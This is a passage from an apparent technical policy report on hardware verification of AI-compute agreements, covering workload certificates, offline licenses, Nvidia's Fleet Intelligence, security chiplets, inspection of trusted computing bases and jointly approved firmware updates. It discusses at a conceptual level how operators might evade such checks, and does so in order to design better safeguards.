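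The Verifier would receive only the hashes, which reveal very little. It could later choose an interval at random and ask the Prover to repeat that part of the run on computers that both sides trust. If running the declared program and data from the interval's starting weights produces its ending weights, the record is probably genuine. The match may not be exact, because small hardware differences can change the results of the same calculation.

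Nvidia's current firmware does not produce such certificates. New firmware would have to record every program it starts and keep a counter that continues after a restart, so that missing records leave a visible gap. Secure boot would also have to reject older firmware without the recording function, even though that firmware has a valid signature from Nvidia.

Accurate records might still not reveal what happened. Baker and colleagues list as an open problem how trusted system software could identify code, models and data that a developer has deliberately disguised. For example, a developer could store a second model's weights in memory labeled as training data and write one program that updates both models. Every hash would be correct, and repeating the calculation would give the right result. Someone would have to study the program closely to notice the second model.

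Baker and colleagues also want thoroughly examined, open-source designs for on-chip secure boot, confidential computing and tamper-proofing, and want chipmakers to adopt them in leading accelerators. New firmware could produce useful records on existing chips, but the security of those chips would still be too weak for an agreement between rivals.

### Licenses that run out

A certificate describes past use, whereas an offline license limits future use. It could work as follows:

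1. The accelerator generates a random number, and its owner sends this to a licensing authority along with the accelerator's identity.
2. The authority signs a license that contains the random number and allows, for example, 10^21 operations.
3. The owner loads the license onto the accelerator. The owner can carry it there on a storage device, so the accelerator does not need an internet connection.
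4. The accelerator checks the signature with a public key stored permanently on the die. It also checks the random number, which prevents the owner from using the same license twice.
5. The accelerator adds 10^21 to its allowance and subtracts each operation it performs. When the allowance reaches zero, it stops.

If the authority gave one such license to each of the 10,000 accelerators, together they could perform at most 10^25 operations, which would take just under six days at the H100's peak rate. The Verifier would not need to see any of the work.

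But the limit applies to all work, and a company that serves an AI model to customers may need its accelerators every day. The authority would have to keep issuing licenses, and the company could use them for a prohibited training run instead. Licensing alone therefore suits a cap on total computation, or a complete halt, better than a limit on the size of each training run. To enforce a limit on each run, the authority could require workload certificates for the previous period before issuing a new license.

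Licensing has a security advantage over attestation. As with secure boot, the accelerator needs to store only a public key, so an attacker who reads out everything in one chip still cannot forge licenses for other chips. To bypass licensing, the attacker would have to change the stored key, interfere with the counter or disable the circuit that stops the chip.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* addresses the last of these attacks by proposing thousands of security blocks, so that disabling a single circuit would no longer defeat the system. Ansari explains that each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors and would control some logic that the accelerator cannot work without. Ten thousand blocks would use at most 400 million transistors, or half a percent of the 80 billion in an H100. However, the blocks would be spread across the chip, with no single boundary to protect them.

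A cheaper option is to compare the H100's existing performance counters with a maximum set by the license. Ansari considers this the weakest design against a determined attacker, because Nvidia built the counters for debugging and made them accessible through firmware. Ansari would use the counters in the near term for domestic regulation, where cloud providers cooperate, but prefers a guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure where the parties need more assurance.

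A licensing authority could also abuse its position by refusing to renew a rival's licenses in a crisis. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. This would protect each state from arbitrary shutdown, but if approval had to be unanimous, one state could block action against itself.

### Caliptra and the open root of trust

If a chip's root of trust is proprietary, a rival state has to accept the vendor's description of the circuits that all later evidence depends on. Caliptra is an open design for a root of trust that chipmakers can build into a processor, an accelerator or a network chip. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia announced it in 2022 through the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares data-center hardware designs. The CHIPS Alliance, a Linux Foundation project, publishes the circuit design and firmware.

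Caliptra gives a chip its cryptographic identity, measures the firmware that starts it, and signs the measurements, so it covers the beginning of the attestation chain. It does not count operations, record training runs or enforce licenses, though a chipmaker could add such functions and use Caliptra to check their firmware. Ansari notes that Petrie and colleagues also recommend it as a possible basis for the guarantee processor.

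A company that supports the Caliptra project might not have built the block into its accelerators. When Nvidia describes attestation on Blackwell and Vera Rubin, it refers to its own root of trust and does not mention Caliptra. A treaty that relied on Caliptra would need confirmation that each accelerator model contains it.

### Vendor-run checks in December 2026

Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 and made it generally available in May 2026. On November 30, 2026, it announced that it would require the service for neoclouds, cloud providers that specialize in AI computing, outside the United States. The service is supposed to let them verify the identity and location of their accelerators for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that administers export controls. Nvidia says the service covers more than 100,000 accelerators. That is still a small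 share of the hardware its customers have, given that Nvidia's own cloud service runs on hundreds of thousands.

Earlier in November, Nvidia reportedly made enrollment a condition of official partner status for cloud providers in Southeast Asia (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*). The November 30 announcement did not give a start date for the wider requirement or the exact method for checking location (TecnoAndroid, *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri*, 2026). Nvidia also did not specify a penalty for providers that don't comply.

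Only part of the information in Fleet Intelligence depends on keys in the accelerator:

| Information | Source | Signed with a key on the die? |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and firmware state of Blackwell and Vera Rubin accelerators | The accelerator | Yes |
| Inventory details of Hopper accelerators | Software agent on the server | No |
| Utilization, temperature and power use | Software agent on the server | No |
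| Site labels | The operator, through the agent | No |
| Downloadable inventory report | Nvidia's cloud service | No, Nvidia's service signs it |

Fleet Intelligence supports Hopper accelerators but does not support attestation on them, even though the H100 can attest in confidential-computing mode. For these older chips, the service relies on a software agent running on the owner's server. Nvidia has published the agent's code, which lets customers see what it collects, but a dishonest owner could still run an altered copy.

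According to Nvidia's *Reports*, a valid signature on an inventory report proves that Fleet Intelligence produced the file and that nobody has changed it since. The file can still contain false information that the operator supplied. Nvidia's *Inventory* instructs operators to enter a machine's zone and group labels when they enroll it, so an operator could label a machine in Shenzhen as being in Kuala Lumpur. Accelerators that the operator never enrolls do not appear in the report.

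A better location check uses the accelerator's key and the speed of light. A server at a known place sends the accelerator a message and measures how long the signed reply takes. If a server in Kuala Lumpur receives the reply within 10 milliseconds, the accelerator can be no more than 1,500 kilometers away, which rules out mainland China. Network delays can make the accelerator appear farther away than it is, but not closer. The check works only if the key stays secret, because someone who extracted it could answer from a computer in Malaysia while the accelerator worked in China.

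Researchers have demonstrated this method on H100s. Transformer reports an IAPS estimate that it would need 100 to 500 servers around the world, which at about $25,000 each would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The necessary firmware update might cost less than $1 million and take as little as six months. Nvidia has worked on software that estimates location from network delays, but Nvidia has not confirmed that the required audits will use signed replies of this kind.

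Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. It would direct the US Commerce Department to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad. In *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, Eastland cites unnamed sources who said that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed on December 3, 2026, to include the measure in the final version of the annual defense bill. As of December 4, Congress had not passed the defense bill.

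The bill would accept facility inspections or company statements as alternatives to on-die attestation, according to Infobae's summary of a report in MIT Technology Review. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could implement them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) adds that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not confirm his account.

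Even a reliable location check is a much narrower task than verifying a treaty on AI development. An occasional signed reply can show that an accelerator is still in Malaysia, but not what work its owner runs on it. A treaty's Verifier needs a nearly complete record of that work, even if the accelerators are where their owner declared them. In export control, an American agency relies on an American company to track chips that the company sold, whereas a treaty would also require China to accept evidence from that company. Chinese authorities have already questioned the security of Nvidia's chips.

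Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027. According to Infobae, it would require a license to operate advanced chips, and each chip would have to verify its license before connecting. This would bring American export control close to the offline licensing that RAND examined in 2024, whereas the Chip Security Act could reveal where a diverted chip is but not stop it from working.

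## The case for a security chiplet inside the accelerator package

A state that distrusts Nvidia has little hope of examining one security block among the 80 billion transistors of an H100. It would have a better chance if the same circuits were on a separate small die, with a published design, that was added to the accelerator only at packaging. This security chiplet would still be close to the signals it has to check, and an attacker could not remove it without opening the package.

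### Several dies in one package

Makers of AI accelerators already combine several dies in a package. In a typical design, the compute die and the HBM stacks lie side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon that contains the wiring between them. The interposer has room for thousands of very fine connections. According to *On the Thermal Vulnerability of 3D-Stacked High-Bandwidth Memory Architectures* (2025), these provide roughly ten times the bandwidth of memory outside the package.

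Size and cost also favor combining several dies in one package. Chipmaking equipment cannot print a die above a certain size, so a designer who wants more circuits has to join several. Smaller dies waste less silicon because a defect ruins only the die it falls on. Memory also needs a different manufacturing process from logic.

Different companies can make the dies if they agree on the link between them. Universal Chiplet Interconnect Express (UCIe) is an open standard for such links. ServerNews' *2,5 Тбайт/с на 1 мм* lists Intel, AMD, TSMC, Google Cloud and Microsoft among the members of the UCIe consortium. A security chiplet with a UCIe connection could, in principle, work beside any compute die that also has one.

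### What a separate die makes possible

The parties could agree on a design and have a foundry make the chiplets separately from the accelerator. Before packaging, inspectors from both sides could scan random samples of the chiplets and compare the scans with the published design. Petrie and Aarne suggest this check for guarantee processors in general. The accelerator vendor would not have to show the inspectors its compute die.

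A chiplet that only checks firmware and signs records does not need the most advanced manufacturing process. More foundries offer older processes, which produce larger transistors that inspectors can image more easily. Vendors could use the same chiplet in several accelerators, whereas an on-die block needs a new examination each time a vendor builds it into another die.

The package also gives the chiplet some protection that a module on a circuit board lacks. An attacker who wants to tap or cut the link has to open the package and work on tiny connections without destroying an expensive accelerator. Petrie and Aarne suggest placing the guarantee processor near fragile parts, such as interconnect channels, to make tampering even harder.

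### Beside the compute die, on the data path or under the memory

A management chiplet beside the compute die is the easiest version to build. It would hold the keys, check the other dies' firmware and sign attestations for the whole package. Semiconductor Engineering's *Securing Chiplet-Based Platforms* describes a similar central root of trust that confirms the required chiplets have started in approved configurations and sets the rules for debugging and updates. The management chiplet's messages are short, so a slow link is enough. The accelerator vendor would have to build the other end of that link, and the packaging house would have to mount the extra die.

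The weakness of this version is that the chiplet gets its information about the workload only from the compute die. If the vendor's firmware reports half the operations that the accelerator performed, the chiplet will produce a valid signature for the false total.

An interlock chiplet would sit between the compute die and the connections that leave the package, where it could record or block traffic to other accelerators. On an H100, this traffic can reach about 1 terabyte per second. The short link inside the package could probably carry that much. According to the UCIe Consortium's *Specifications*, the latest version of the standard can carry about 2.5 terabytes per second to memory for each millimeter of die edge. At that density, the H100's external traffic would need less than half a millimeter of edge.

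However, the chiplet would also have to buffer and encrypt the data and drive the external connections, so it could not be as small or simple as a management chiplet. Connections take up a lot of silicon. On a 73-square-millimeter open academic chiplet that Scheffler (2026) presented, the link to other dies occupies 11 percent of the area and the HBM interface another 25 percent. The accelerator vendor would also have to route every external connection through the chiplet and share details of proprietary links such as NVLink.

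*2.5D Root of Trust* (2020) argues against dedicated security chiplets. A security chiplet becomes a bottleneck if all communication between dies has to pass through it, and the cost of trustworthy manufacturing for both the chiplet and the interposer may make the scheme uneconomic. The paper proposes putting the security circuits in the interposer, an idea that Nabeel, Ashraf and colleagues had worked out with Arm components in *An Interposer-Based Root of Trust* (2019). *Coherence Attacks and Countermeasures in Interposer-Based Systems* (2021) extends this approach to check every packet that an untrusted chiplet sends into the interposer, so that only the interposer needs a trusted manufacturer.

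These three papers cover systems where several processors share memory, so their security circuits have to inspect the traffic inside the package. An interlock for an AI agreement could guard only the external links and ignore the 3 terabytes per second that move between an H100 and its memory. The bottleneck objection is therefore weaker here. The interposer still needs a trusted manufacturer, because its wiring determines whether any connection bypasses the chiplet.

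The third possible site is under the memory. Each HBM stack has several layers of memory on top of a base die, according to Electronic Design's *HBM4 and SPHBM4*. Petrie's *Guaranteeable Memory*, presented at a 2025 workshop, proposes an open-source "guarantee chiplet" beneath the HBM stacks that would observe memory traffic directly. It could take snapshots of the memory, record the accelerator's instructions, or recheck random parts of a declared workload, as the guarantee processor in a separate module would.

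This gives the chiplet a much better view of the workload than a management chiplet has. Petrie argues that the evidence would not depend on the integrity of the compute die, and that the HBM standard would let the same design work with several leading accelerators. The stack above the chiplet would also make it hard to reach.

The chiplet is only partly independent of the compute die. The die can keep small intermediate results in its own memory, where the chiplet cannot read them, although the weights of a large model will not fit there. If the die encrypted its data before storing it, the chiplet could read nothing useful. The H100 does not encrypt its HBM, but an agreement would have to require later accelerators to leave it unencrypted or share the keys. Accelerators also tend to spread data across several HBM stacks, so the chiplets would have to combine their observations.

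The data rate is also high. *IP sub-system takes chiplet memory bandwidth to 1.2 TBps* (Elliott, 2024) reports a bandwidth of 1.2 terabytes per second for an HBM3E-generation memory interface. A complete record of traffic at that rate would grow by about 100 petabytes a day, so the chiplet would have to sample the traffic or reduce it to hashes. Any extra computation would also add heat directly below the memory layers.

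Memory makers, the accelerator vendor and the packaging house would all have to cooperate. Marvell's *Custom HBM Compute Architecture* names Micron, Samsung and SK hynix as its partners in adapting HBM to particular accelerators. Marvell says its custom interfaces allow up to 25 percent more area for computation and cut memory interface power by 70 percent. Such gains give vendors a commercial reason to change the parts around the memory, which could create an opportunity to add verification circuits. But if each vendor adopts a different interface, a single guarantee chiplet will no longer work with all of them.

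A common link could preserve that advantage. *On-Package Memory with Universal Chiplet Interconnect Express (UCIe)* (Das Sharma, Choudhary and colleagues, 2025) proposed connecting existing HBM to the processor through a logic die with a UCIe link. UCIe 4.0, released on November 12, 2026 (TechPowerUp, *UCIe Consortium Advances from Chiplet Connectivity to System-Level Integration*), now standardizes links to such dies. Verification circuits could go in these logic dies, but only in accelerators that connect memory this way.

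### How one die authenticates another

Wherever the security chiplet sits, it must verify that the compute die is genuine, and the compute die must refuse to work with a substitute chiplet. The UCIe Consortium's *UCIe Tutorial* (2023) places firmware authentication in a management unit on each chiplet. Version 3.0 of the UCIe standard, released in 2025, mainly added faster links and better management, including an emergency shutdown signal (StorageNewsletter, 2025). A security chiplet might use such a signal to stop the accelerator if the vendor designed the compute die to respond to it.

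An amendment to the standard goes further. It defines a hardened module on each chiplet, called a Chiplet Trust Agent, and a Security Director that checks these modules. It also defines lifecycle states, which distinguish, for example, a chiplet in normal use from one that engineers have opened up for failure analysis. UCIe 4.0 includes the associated check, Trusted Reporting of Chiplet State. With the security chiplet as Security Director, authentication could work as follows:

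1. During assembly, the security chiplet and the trust agent on the compute die establish a shared secret.
2. At startup, both derive a fresh key from this secret.
3. The security chiplet sends the compute die a random number.
4. The trust agent computes a short code from the key, the random number and the die's current state, including whether its test and debugging connections are open.
5. The security chiplet computes the same code from the state it expects. If the codes differ, the compute die has the wrong key or is in the wrong state.
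6. If the codes match, the security chiplet releases a key that the compute die needs to start work. It repeats the check during operation.
7. The security chiplet signs a statement about the package with its own private key and sends it to the Verifier.

An agreement would need to add the key release and the signed statement. The UCIe check uses a shared key for efficiency, so anyone who can check its authentication code can also forge one. The code can authenticate one die to another inside the package, but it is poor evidence for an outside Verifier.

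The parties would also have to decide which die acts as Security Director. If the vendor gives that role to its own compute die, a proprietary component will determine whether the open one is trustworthy.

Authentication also gives little assurance about the data that follow. UCIe 4.0 protects management messages from alteration, but an interlock depends on the much faster data link. Semiconductor Engineering's *From Monolithic SoCs To Chiplets* warns that attackers may replay messages or exploit the protocol if the link does not firmly establish each die's identity. An extra die between the security chiplet and the compute die could pass on the authentication messages unchanged, then alter the data. The two genuine dies could prevent this by using their authentication exchange to agree on keys for encrypting the data link.

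Some researchers would avoid giving one chiplet authority over the rest. *InterPUF* (2026) instead puts the authentication circuits in the interposer. They use physically unclonable functions, which turn tiny manufacturing differences into a fingerprint, and multi-party computation, which lets participants compute a joint result without revealing their inputs. The design stayed efficient in simulations as the number of chiplets grew, but this is early evidence because simulations do not show how the circuits would resist someone with physical access. UCIe 4.0 is also too recent for accelerators already on sale to have followed the finished specification.

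### What the packaging house could change

A packaging house receives good dies from several suppliers and returns a closed package. A packaging house that secretly works for the Prover could replace the security chiplet with a similar-looking die that signs false records. The replacement would need a valid key, so the chiplet's maker should install the private key under inspection and never give the packaging house access to it. The shared secret is more exposed than the private key because the dies establish it during assembly.

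The packaging house could also leave the genuine chiplet in place and rewire the interposer to give the compute die a second connection to the outside. The security chiplet would still pass every authentication check.

*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveys threats and countermeasures from chip design through manufacturing and finds that no single technique gives enough protection. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) lists three of the attacks in that survey: malicious circuits in designs bought from other companies, hidden changes to the chemical doping of transistors, and die substitution at packaging. Nobody can patch these attacks once the hardware is in use. The doping attack is also a problem for the chiplet's supporters, because an ordinary layout scan may not reveal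 it.

X-rays of a finished package can show an extra die or one of the wrong size, but inspectors would normally have to take the package apart to examine the circuits. If the packaging house altered 1 percent of the 10,000 accelerators, inspectors would need a sample of roughly 300, the same as for opened enclosures, but they would have to dismantle every accelerator in the sample. They could reduce these losses by watching the packaging line, recording each die that enters it and testing interposers before assembly. Ilhan and colleagues recommend several layers of protection, with the strictest checks on the most critical chips, and suggest that neutral third parties do the verification. A security chiplet for an AI treaty would need the strictest checks.

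Cankaya and colleagues draw a different conclusion from the same survey. They propose recording hashes of all data that enter or leave the data center, rather than asking both states to trust one processor. Optical splitters would let the Prover see exactly what the Verifier receives. This avoids the problem of a substituted chiplet, but it covers only the edge of the data center. They estimate that someone could still hide tens of megabits per second in the outputs of AI models running on a fully used cluster. At 30 megabits per second, smuggling out a one-terabyte model would take about three days.

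### When a chiplet is the better choice

A security chiplet is the best of the three placements if a vendor is already designing a new accelerator and both states can inspect the chiplets, the interposers and the packaging line. The chiplet must also observe the workload directly, through the external data path or the memory, or it will still depend on the vendor's compute die for evidence. Under these conditions, it would be easier for outsiders to examine than an on-die block and harder for an attacker to remove than a separate module. If several vendors adopted the same chiplet, the parties could also share the cost of examining it.

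A security chiplet is hard to add without a new package. Even a finished chiplet needs space on the interposer, power, cooling and a matching link on the compute die, so each accelerator product needs its own integration work. Like an on-die block, a chiplet cannot help with accelerators already in data centers.

A management chiplet designed by the vendor and installed by an uninspected packaging house would combine the weaknesses of both alternatives. As with an on-die block, the Verifier would still have to trust the compute die's reports. As with a separate module, someone could leave out or replace the chiplet during assembly. Once the package was closed, inspectors could not examine the chiplet without destroying the accelerator. An on-die block would at least remove the exposed link and the extra assembly step, while a separate module would be easier to inspect.

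## Who can inspect the verifier and who can change it

A state can inspect every circuit in a verification module and still receive a false result if the module depends on something the state has not inspected. Security engineers use the term "trusted computing base" for everything that must work as claimed for the result to be reliable. A rival state has to inspect each part of that base or trust it without inspection.

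Suppose State A receives a signed statement that none of the training runs on State B's 10,000 accelerators exceeded 10^25 operations. State A needs to know that the hardware measured the real workload, that the firmware counted correctly, that nobody copied the signing key, and that nobody has changed the firmware since the inspection. Where the verifier is placed determines how many components State A has to examine.

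| Placement | What State A has to examine | What it still accepts from the accelerator vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Block on the accelerator die | The block, its connections to the rest of the die, and the firmware around it | Most of the measurements, and the manufacture of the whole die |
| Chiplet that signs the compute die's reports | The chiplet, the interposer and the packaging line | The operation counts |
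| Separate module that collects readings | The module and the enclosure | The readings that the accelerator supplies |
| Separate module with an interlock | The module, the interlock and the enclosure, including any other data path | The accelerator's peak rate |

### An open security chip beside an accelerator

OpenTitan is an open-source project that designs root-of-trust chips. *SYNFI* (2022) explains that earlier root-of-trust chips had closed designs, so companies that built them into products had to trust the manufacturer. OpenTitan publishes its circuit designs to remove that need. It describes its standalone chip, Earl Grey, as a low-power secure microcontroller. The chip has a small processor that runs at 100 megahertz.

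OpenTitan's *CHIP_EARLGREY_ASIC Synthesis Results* (2024) put the Earl Grey chip at about 4.4 million gate equivalents, including its memory and external connections. A gate equivalent is the area of a simple four-transistor logic gate, so this corresponds to roughly 18 million transistors. Nvidia says its Rubin accelerator has 336 billion transistors on two dies, about 19,000 times as many. This is an order-of-magnitude comparison, because memory packs transistors more tightly than logic does.

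The ratio understates the difference because anyone can read Earl Grey's design, but Nvidia does not publish Rubin's. An accelerator also contains other processors that could interfere with a security block. Petrie and Aarne cite reports that each Nvidia accelerator has 10 to 40 small control cores, some of which power a system processor that "has full access to everything in the GPU". They add that Nvidia appears to have proved mathematically that the security logic on these cores meets its specification (formal verification), but a rival state cannot check such a proof without the code.

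In other respects, the ratio overstates the difference. Much of an accelerator consists of repeated circuits, such as Rubin's 224 streaming multiprocessors, so an inspector who understood one would mainly have to confirm that the others match it. Most of these circuits also don't need access to the security block or its keys. An inspector could skip them, but only after confirming that no hidden connection exists.

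Earl Grey is also much smaller than the guarantee processor that Petrie and Aarne would like, which would match the arithmetic power of one streaming multiprocessor. Dividing Rubin's transistors equally among its multiprocessors gives 1.5 billion each, about 85 times as many as Earl Grey has. The accelerator would then have only 224 times as many transistors as its verifier. The designers could limit the damage from a flaw by keeping the keys in a small chip like Earl Grey and putting the arithmetic in a separate unit. A flaw in that unit could cause the verifier to miss a violation, but would not let anyone forge the verifier's signature.

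### From published code to a finished chip

Inspectors who have read the published code still need to confirm that the finished chip matches it. A synthesis program translates the code into logic gates, engineers arrange the gates into a layout, and a foundry manufactures the chip. Someone could change the design at any of these steps.

Even the open-source OpenTitan depends on suppliers that outsiders may be unable to inspect. Its synthesis results come from a commercial program and list a foundry revision separately from the public code revision. Foundries normally supply some memory and analog components under confidential terms, so the public code may not cover all of the chip's circuitry.

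Inspectors could scan a random sample of the finished chips, as they could with chiplets. They would then have to check whether the scanned layout matches the published hardware description, which Baker and colleagues list as an open research problem. A security chip's small size makes this problem easier, but no established method yet gives two rival states the assurance they would need.

Even a chip that matches its published design can contain a deliberate weakness. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the US National Security Agency weakened two public cryptographic standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. They recommend that designers justify every choice to an international review, so that reviewers notice any unexplained constant or unusual circuit. Some states might accept only a new design that they helped create. Aarne and Petrie expect reviewers to have more success with firmware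 and logic than with enclosures, because physical defenses are harder to prove effective.

Publishing a design also helps attackers look for flaws, as *SYNFI* warns. *SYNFI* addresses this by testing the chip's defenses against induced faults before manufacture. Secrecy would offer limited protection in an agreement between major powers, because a state with advanced laboratories could probably recover much of a closed design. It would also prevent independent experts from finding flaws before attackers do.

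### A published block inside a closed die

Supporters of on-die security can reply that the vendor needs to publish only the security block and could keep the rest of the accelerator secret. Caliptra already offers an open block of this kind, and OpenTitan has worked on one called Darjeeling. *Unleashing OpenTitan's Potential* (2024) described Earl Grey, another OpenTitan design, as proven in silicon, whereas developers had announced Darjeeling but not yet fully implemented it.

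Publishing the block's design would let State A examine its cryptography, firmware checks and rules for using keys, which are important parts of the trusted computing base. But a block inside a larger die also depends on the circuits around it. Earl Grey has its own circuits for managing power, clocks, resets and the chip's lifecycle state, and they occupy about 65,000 gate equivalents, or 1.5 percent of the chip. In an accelerator, the vendor would normally supply much of this support from outside the published block.

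Several claims would therefore still rest on the vendor:

- The power supply must stay within safe limits, or the block might accept an invalid signature.
- The clock must keep accurate time. If it ran at half speed, a 90-day license would last 180 days.
- Debug connections must stay closed. The published design may show that the block locks its own debug port, but not that the rest of the die lacks another route to its keys.
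- Memory requests must return the real data. The block might ask for part of a model's weights and receive something else from the vendor's memory controller.
- The manufactured block must match the published one.

The last claim is especially difficult because the foundry makes the block and the accelerator with the same set of masks, the patterns that define a chip's circuits. This makes diversion harder, but it also means inspectors cannot obtain the block alone. To scan it, they have to destroy an accelerator, and their images may reveal the vendor's proprietary circuits.

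As a compromise, a vendor could let inspectors see the block and a narrow strip around it. They could follow every wire across the boundary and rule out some hidden connections, with far less work than examining 336 billion transistors. But the wires that carry clock signals, memory data and operation counts lead into the closed part of the die, where the inspectors would have to stop. A published block could give State A good reason to believe a statement about the accelerator's firmware, but much weaker support for a statement about the number of operations.

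### An inspected module beside an uninspected accelerator

State A may have to trust parts of the accelerator even after inspecting the whole of a separate module. If the module reads the accelerator's own operation counter, that counter and the firmware behind it are part of the trusted computing base. If the module instead reads the instructions sent to the accelerator, State A has to trust the accelerator to carry them out.

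An interlock reduces this dependence for communication. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors and 50 petaflops* (2026) reports that a Vera Rubin rack contains 220 trillion transistors. If an interlock controlled every connection out of each rack, State A would not need to inspect any of those transistors to learn which racks exchanged data.

The module can check work inside the accelerator by recomputing random parts of the declared results. Petrie and Aarne warn that this would be harder if the results depend on internal state that the module cannot read. The checks also need careful timing, or the accelerator could change the data before the module reads it. Without an interlock or recomputation, a separate module's signature can be trusted, but its measurements may not be accurate.

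### Programmable logic and processors that vote

The parties may still distrust whoever manufactures the module. One option in the flexHEG proposal is a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose logic the user configures after manufacture. The configuration can be public, and the chip's regular structure may make irregularities easier to find. The parties can also load one of many layouts that perform the same function, so a manufacturer trying to hide a malicious circuit would not know in advance which part of the chip would hold the keys or count the operations.

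An FPGA does not remove the manufacturer from the trusted computing base. Inspectors still have to examine the circuits that load the configuration, since these could alter it. They also need assurance that nobody can replace the approved configuration later.

Another option is to buy guarantee processors from several makers, give them the same instructions and compare their outputs. With two processors, the device can lock whenever they disagree, as in Aarne and Petrie's proposal for two rival blocs. With three, it can follow the majority.

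Voting makes the device more tolerant of ordinary faults. If 1 percent of processors fail independently in a year and nobody replaces them, about 200 of 10,000 devices with two processors each would lock. With three processors each, only about three would lose their majority.

Petrie and Aarne warn that using processors from several makers may increase the risk that someone sabotages the accelerator through a single compromised processor. Voting reduces this risk but does not remove it. One processor cannot outvote the other two, but it might disrupt a connection all three share. If the device locked after repeated disagreements, the compromised processor could also trigger the lock.

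Majority voting also creates a political problem because two makers can outvote the third. Two rival states would therefore need a third maker that neither expects to side with the other. They would also have to inspect the circuit that counts the votes, since a single hidden flaw in it could make the processors' votes irrelevant. Cankaya and colleagues propose a network device that needs no jointly trusted processor, which would avoid this problem for the traffic it covers.

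Extra copies on the accelerator die do not provide the same protection. The same vendor would design all the blocks that *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* describes, and the same foundry would make them. A backdoor in the design would appear in every block.

The states could instead supply hardware for each other. Each would build the enclosures for the other's accelerators, which would give it a reason to make those enclosures hard to open. Aarne and Petrie consider this promising for enclosures but probably not for guarantee processors. A state that built its rival's processors might leave a flaw in the licensing mechanism and later use it to restrict the rival's accelerators.

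### Vendor keys and shared approval

Even a perfect inspection covers only the firmware present at the time. Whoever can authorize an update can change what the verifier records or permits. For accelerators on the market, the vendor normally holds this power, because secure boot accepts only firmware the vendor has signed.

A vendor can fix a flaw without anyone's consent, but it could also sign firmware that omits some workloads from its statements, perhaps under pressure from its government. Attestation would let State A reject statements from the altered version, but only if the root of trust measures the firmware correctly. Attestation also wouldn't protect State B from an American vendor's update that shuts down State B's accelerators.

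Petrie and Aarne propose updates that need approval from several named parties. The device stores a list of public keys and the number of signatures it requires. When an update arrives, the device hashes the firmware and checks each signature against that hash. It ignores signatures from anyone not on the list and counts each party only once. With five parties and a requirement of four signatures, any two parties can block an update.

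The number of approvals required can depend on the update. A small change to a numerical limit might need a simple majority of approvers, while new firmware might need nearly all of them. Changes to the list of approvers or the number of required signatures should have the strictest requirement, because otherwise a group that could approve minor changes could give itself control over major ones.

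An on-die block could follow the same procedure, but the vendor would still control the firmware of the other processors on the die. If those processors can affect the block's measurements, the vendor could change their firmware to get around shared approval of the block's own. The parties could require joint approval for all firmware on the accelerator, but then even routine performance improvements would have to wait for a rival state to sign them.

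A separate module with an interlock avoids much of this conflict. The parties can control the module's firmware jointly, while the vendor continues to update the accelerator. This works for rules about communication between accelerators, but not for measurements that come from the accelerator's own firmware.

### When one state refuses a security patch

Shared approval protects each state from changes it has not accepted, but it can also keep a known flaw in place. In one possible agreement, State A and State B must both sign new firmware. Each version expires after three months, as in an example from Aarne and Petrie, so that nobody can avoid new rules by keeping old firmware.

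Both states are using version 7 when State A finds a flaw that lets an owner leave work out of the log. State A writes version 8 to fix it and sends the code to State B. State B compiles the code and confirms that it produces the proposed firmware, but refuses to sign it. State B may suspect a hidden weakness, want a concession in return, or have been using the flaw itself.

If version 7 expires and the agreement has no way to extend it, the accelerators in both states stop. State B can use that prospect to demand concessions. Aarne and Petrie see a particular danger if State B has already found a way around the verifier on its own accelerators, because State B's refusal would then stop only State A's.

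The agreement could require fewer signatures to extend the old version than to approve a new one. A majority rule would not help, because a majority of two states is both of them. If one signature is enough, State A can extend version 7 and keep its accelerators running. However, the flaw remains, and State B can also extend version 7 for its own accelerators.

A single-signature extension would also let State B cheat by signing version 8 in public and secretly extending version 7 for some of its accelerators, which could not detect that a newer version exists. Attestation would reveal the old version on any accelerator that State A could check. Rollback protection, which prevents a device from returning to older firmware, would stop State B from installing version 8 for the check and then removing it. But State B could claim that some accelerators were lost in transit and move them to a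 secret data center.

Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each state's signing key inside a guarantee processor that numbers every signature, so that a secret extension would leave a gap in the sequence or conflict with another entry. They leave the details to further research. Petrie and Aarne point out that proving a party did not sign something would probably require evidence from every device that holds that party's key.

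Another option is a fallback mode that would let the accelerators run small workloads, but not large training runs, if the states could not agree before version 7 expired. This would make a refusal less damaging, although Aarne and Petrie think early devices could not easily support it. If the fallback mode had a flaw, the states could not repair it without the users' cooperation.

The two states could add a neutral third party and require any two of the three signatures. State A and the third party could then approve version 8 over State B's objection. They could also approve rules that disadvantage State B, which is why Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto. It would be easier for states to accept a narrower role in which the third party could help either state extend the use of old firmware for a few weeks, but new code would still need both states' signatures.

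Until the two states agreed, State A would have to treat statements from version 7 as weaker evidence and rely more on inspections or other measurements. If State A's vendor held the only signing key, it could release version 8 immediately and require it for the next license. The patch would reach both states' accelerators sooner, but State B would have to run code it had rejected or lose the use of its hardware.

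## How chips and sealed enclosures have stood up to physical attack

An agreement can require both states to sign every firmware update, but an owner who attacks the hardware directly doesn't need a signature. Researchers have published several successful attacks on commercial chips that are supposed to protect data from the machine's operator, and some recent attacks cost less than $1,000. There is much less public evidence about sealed enclosures for accelerators. Anyone can buy a server and attack it, but probably few outsiders have had an accelerator enclosure to test, so the shorter list of published breaks is weak evidence that enclosures are more secure.

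### What vendors exclude from their promises

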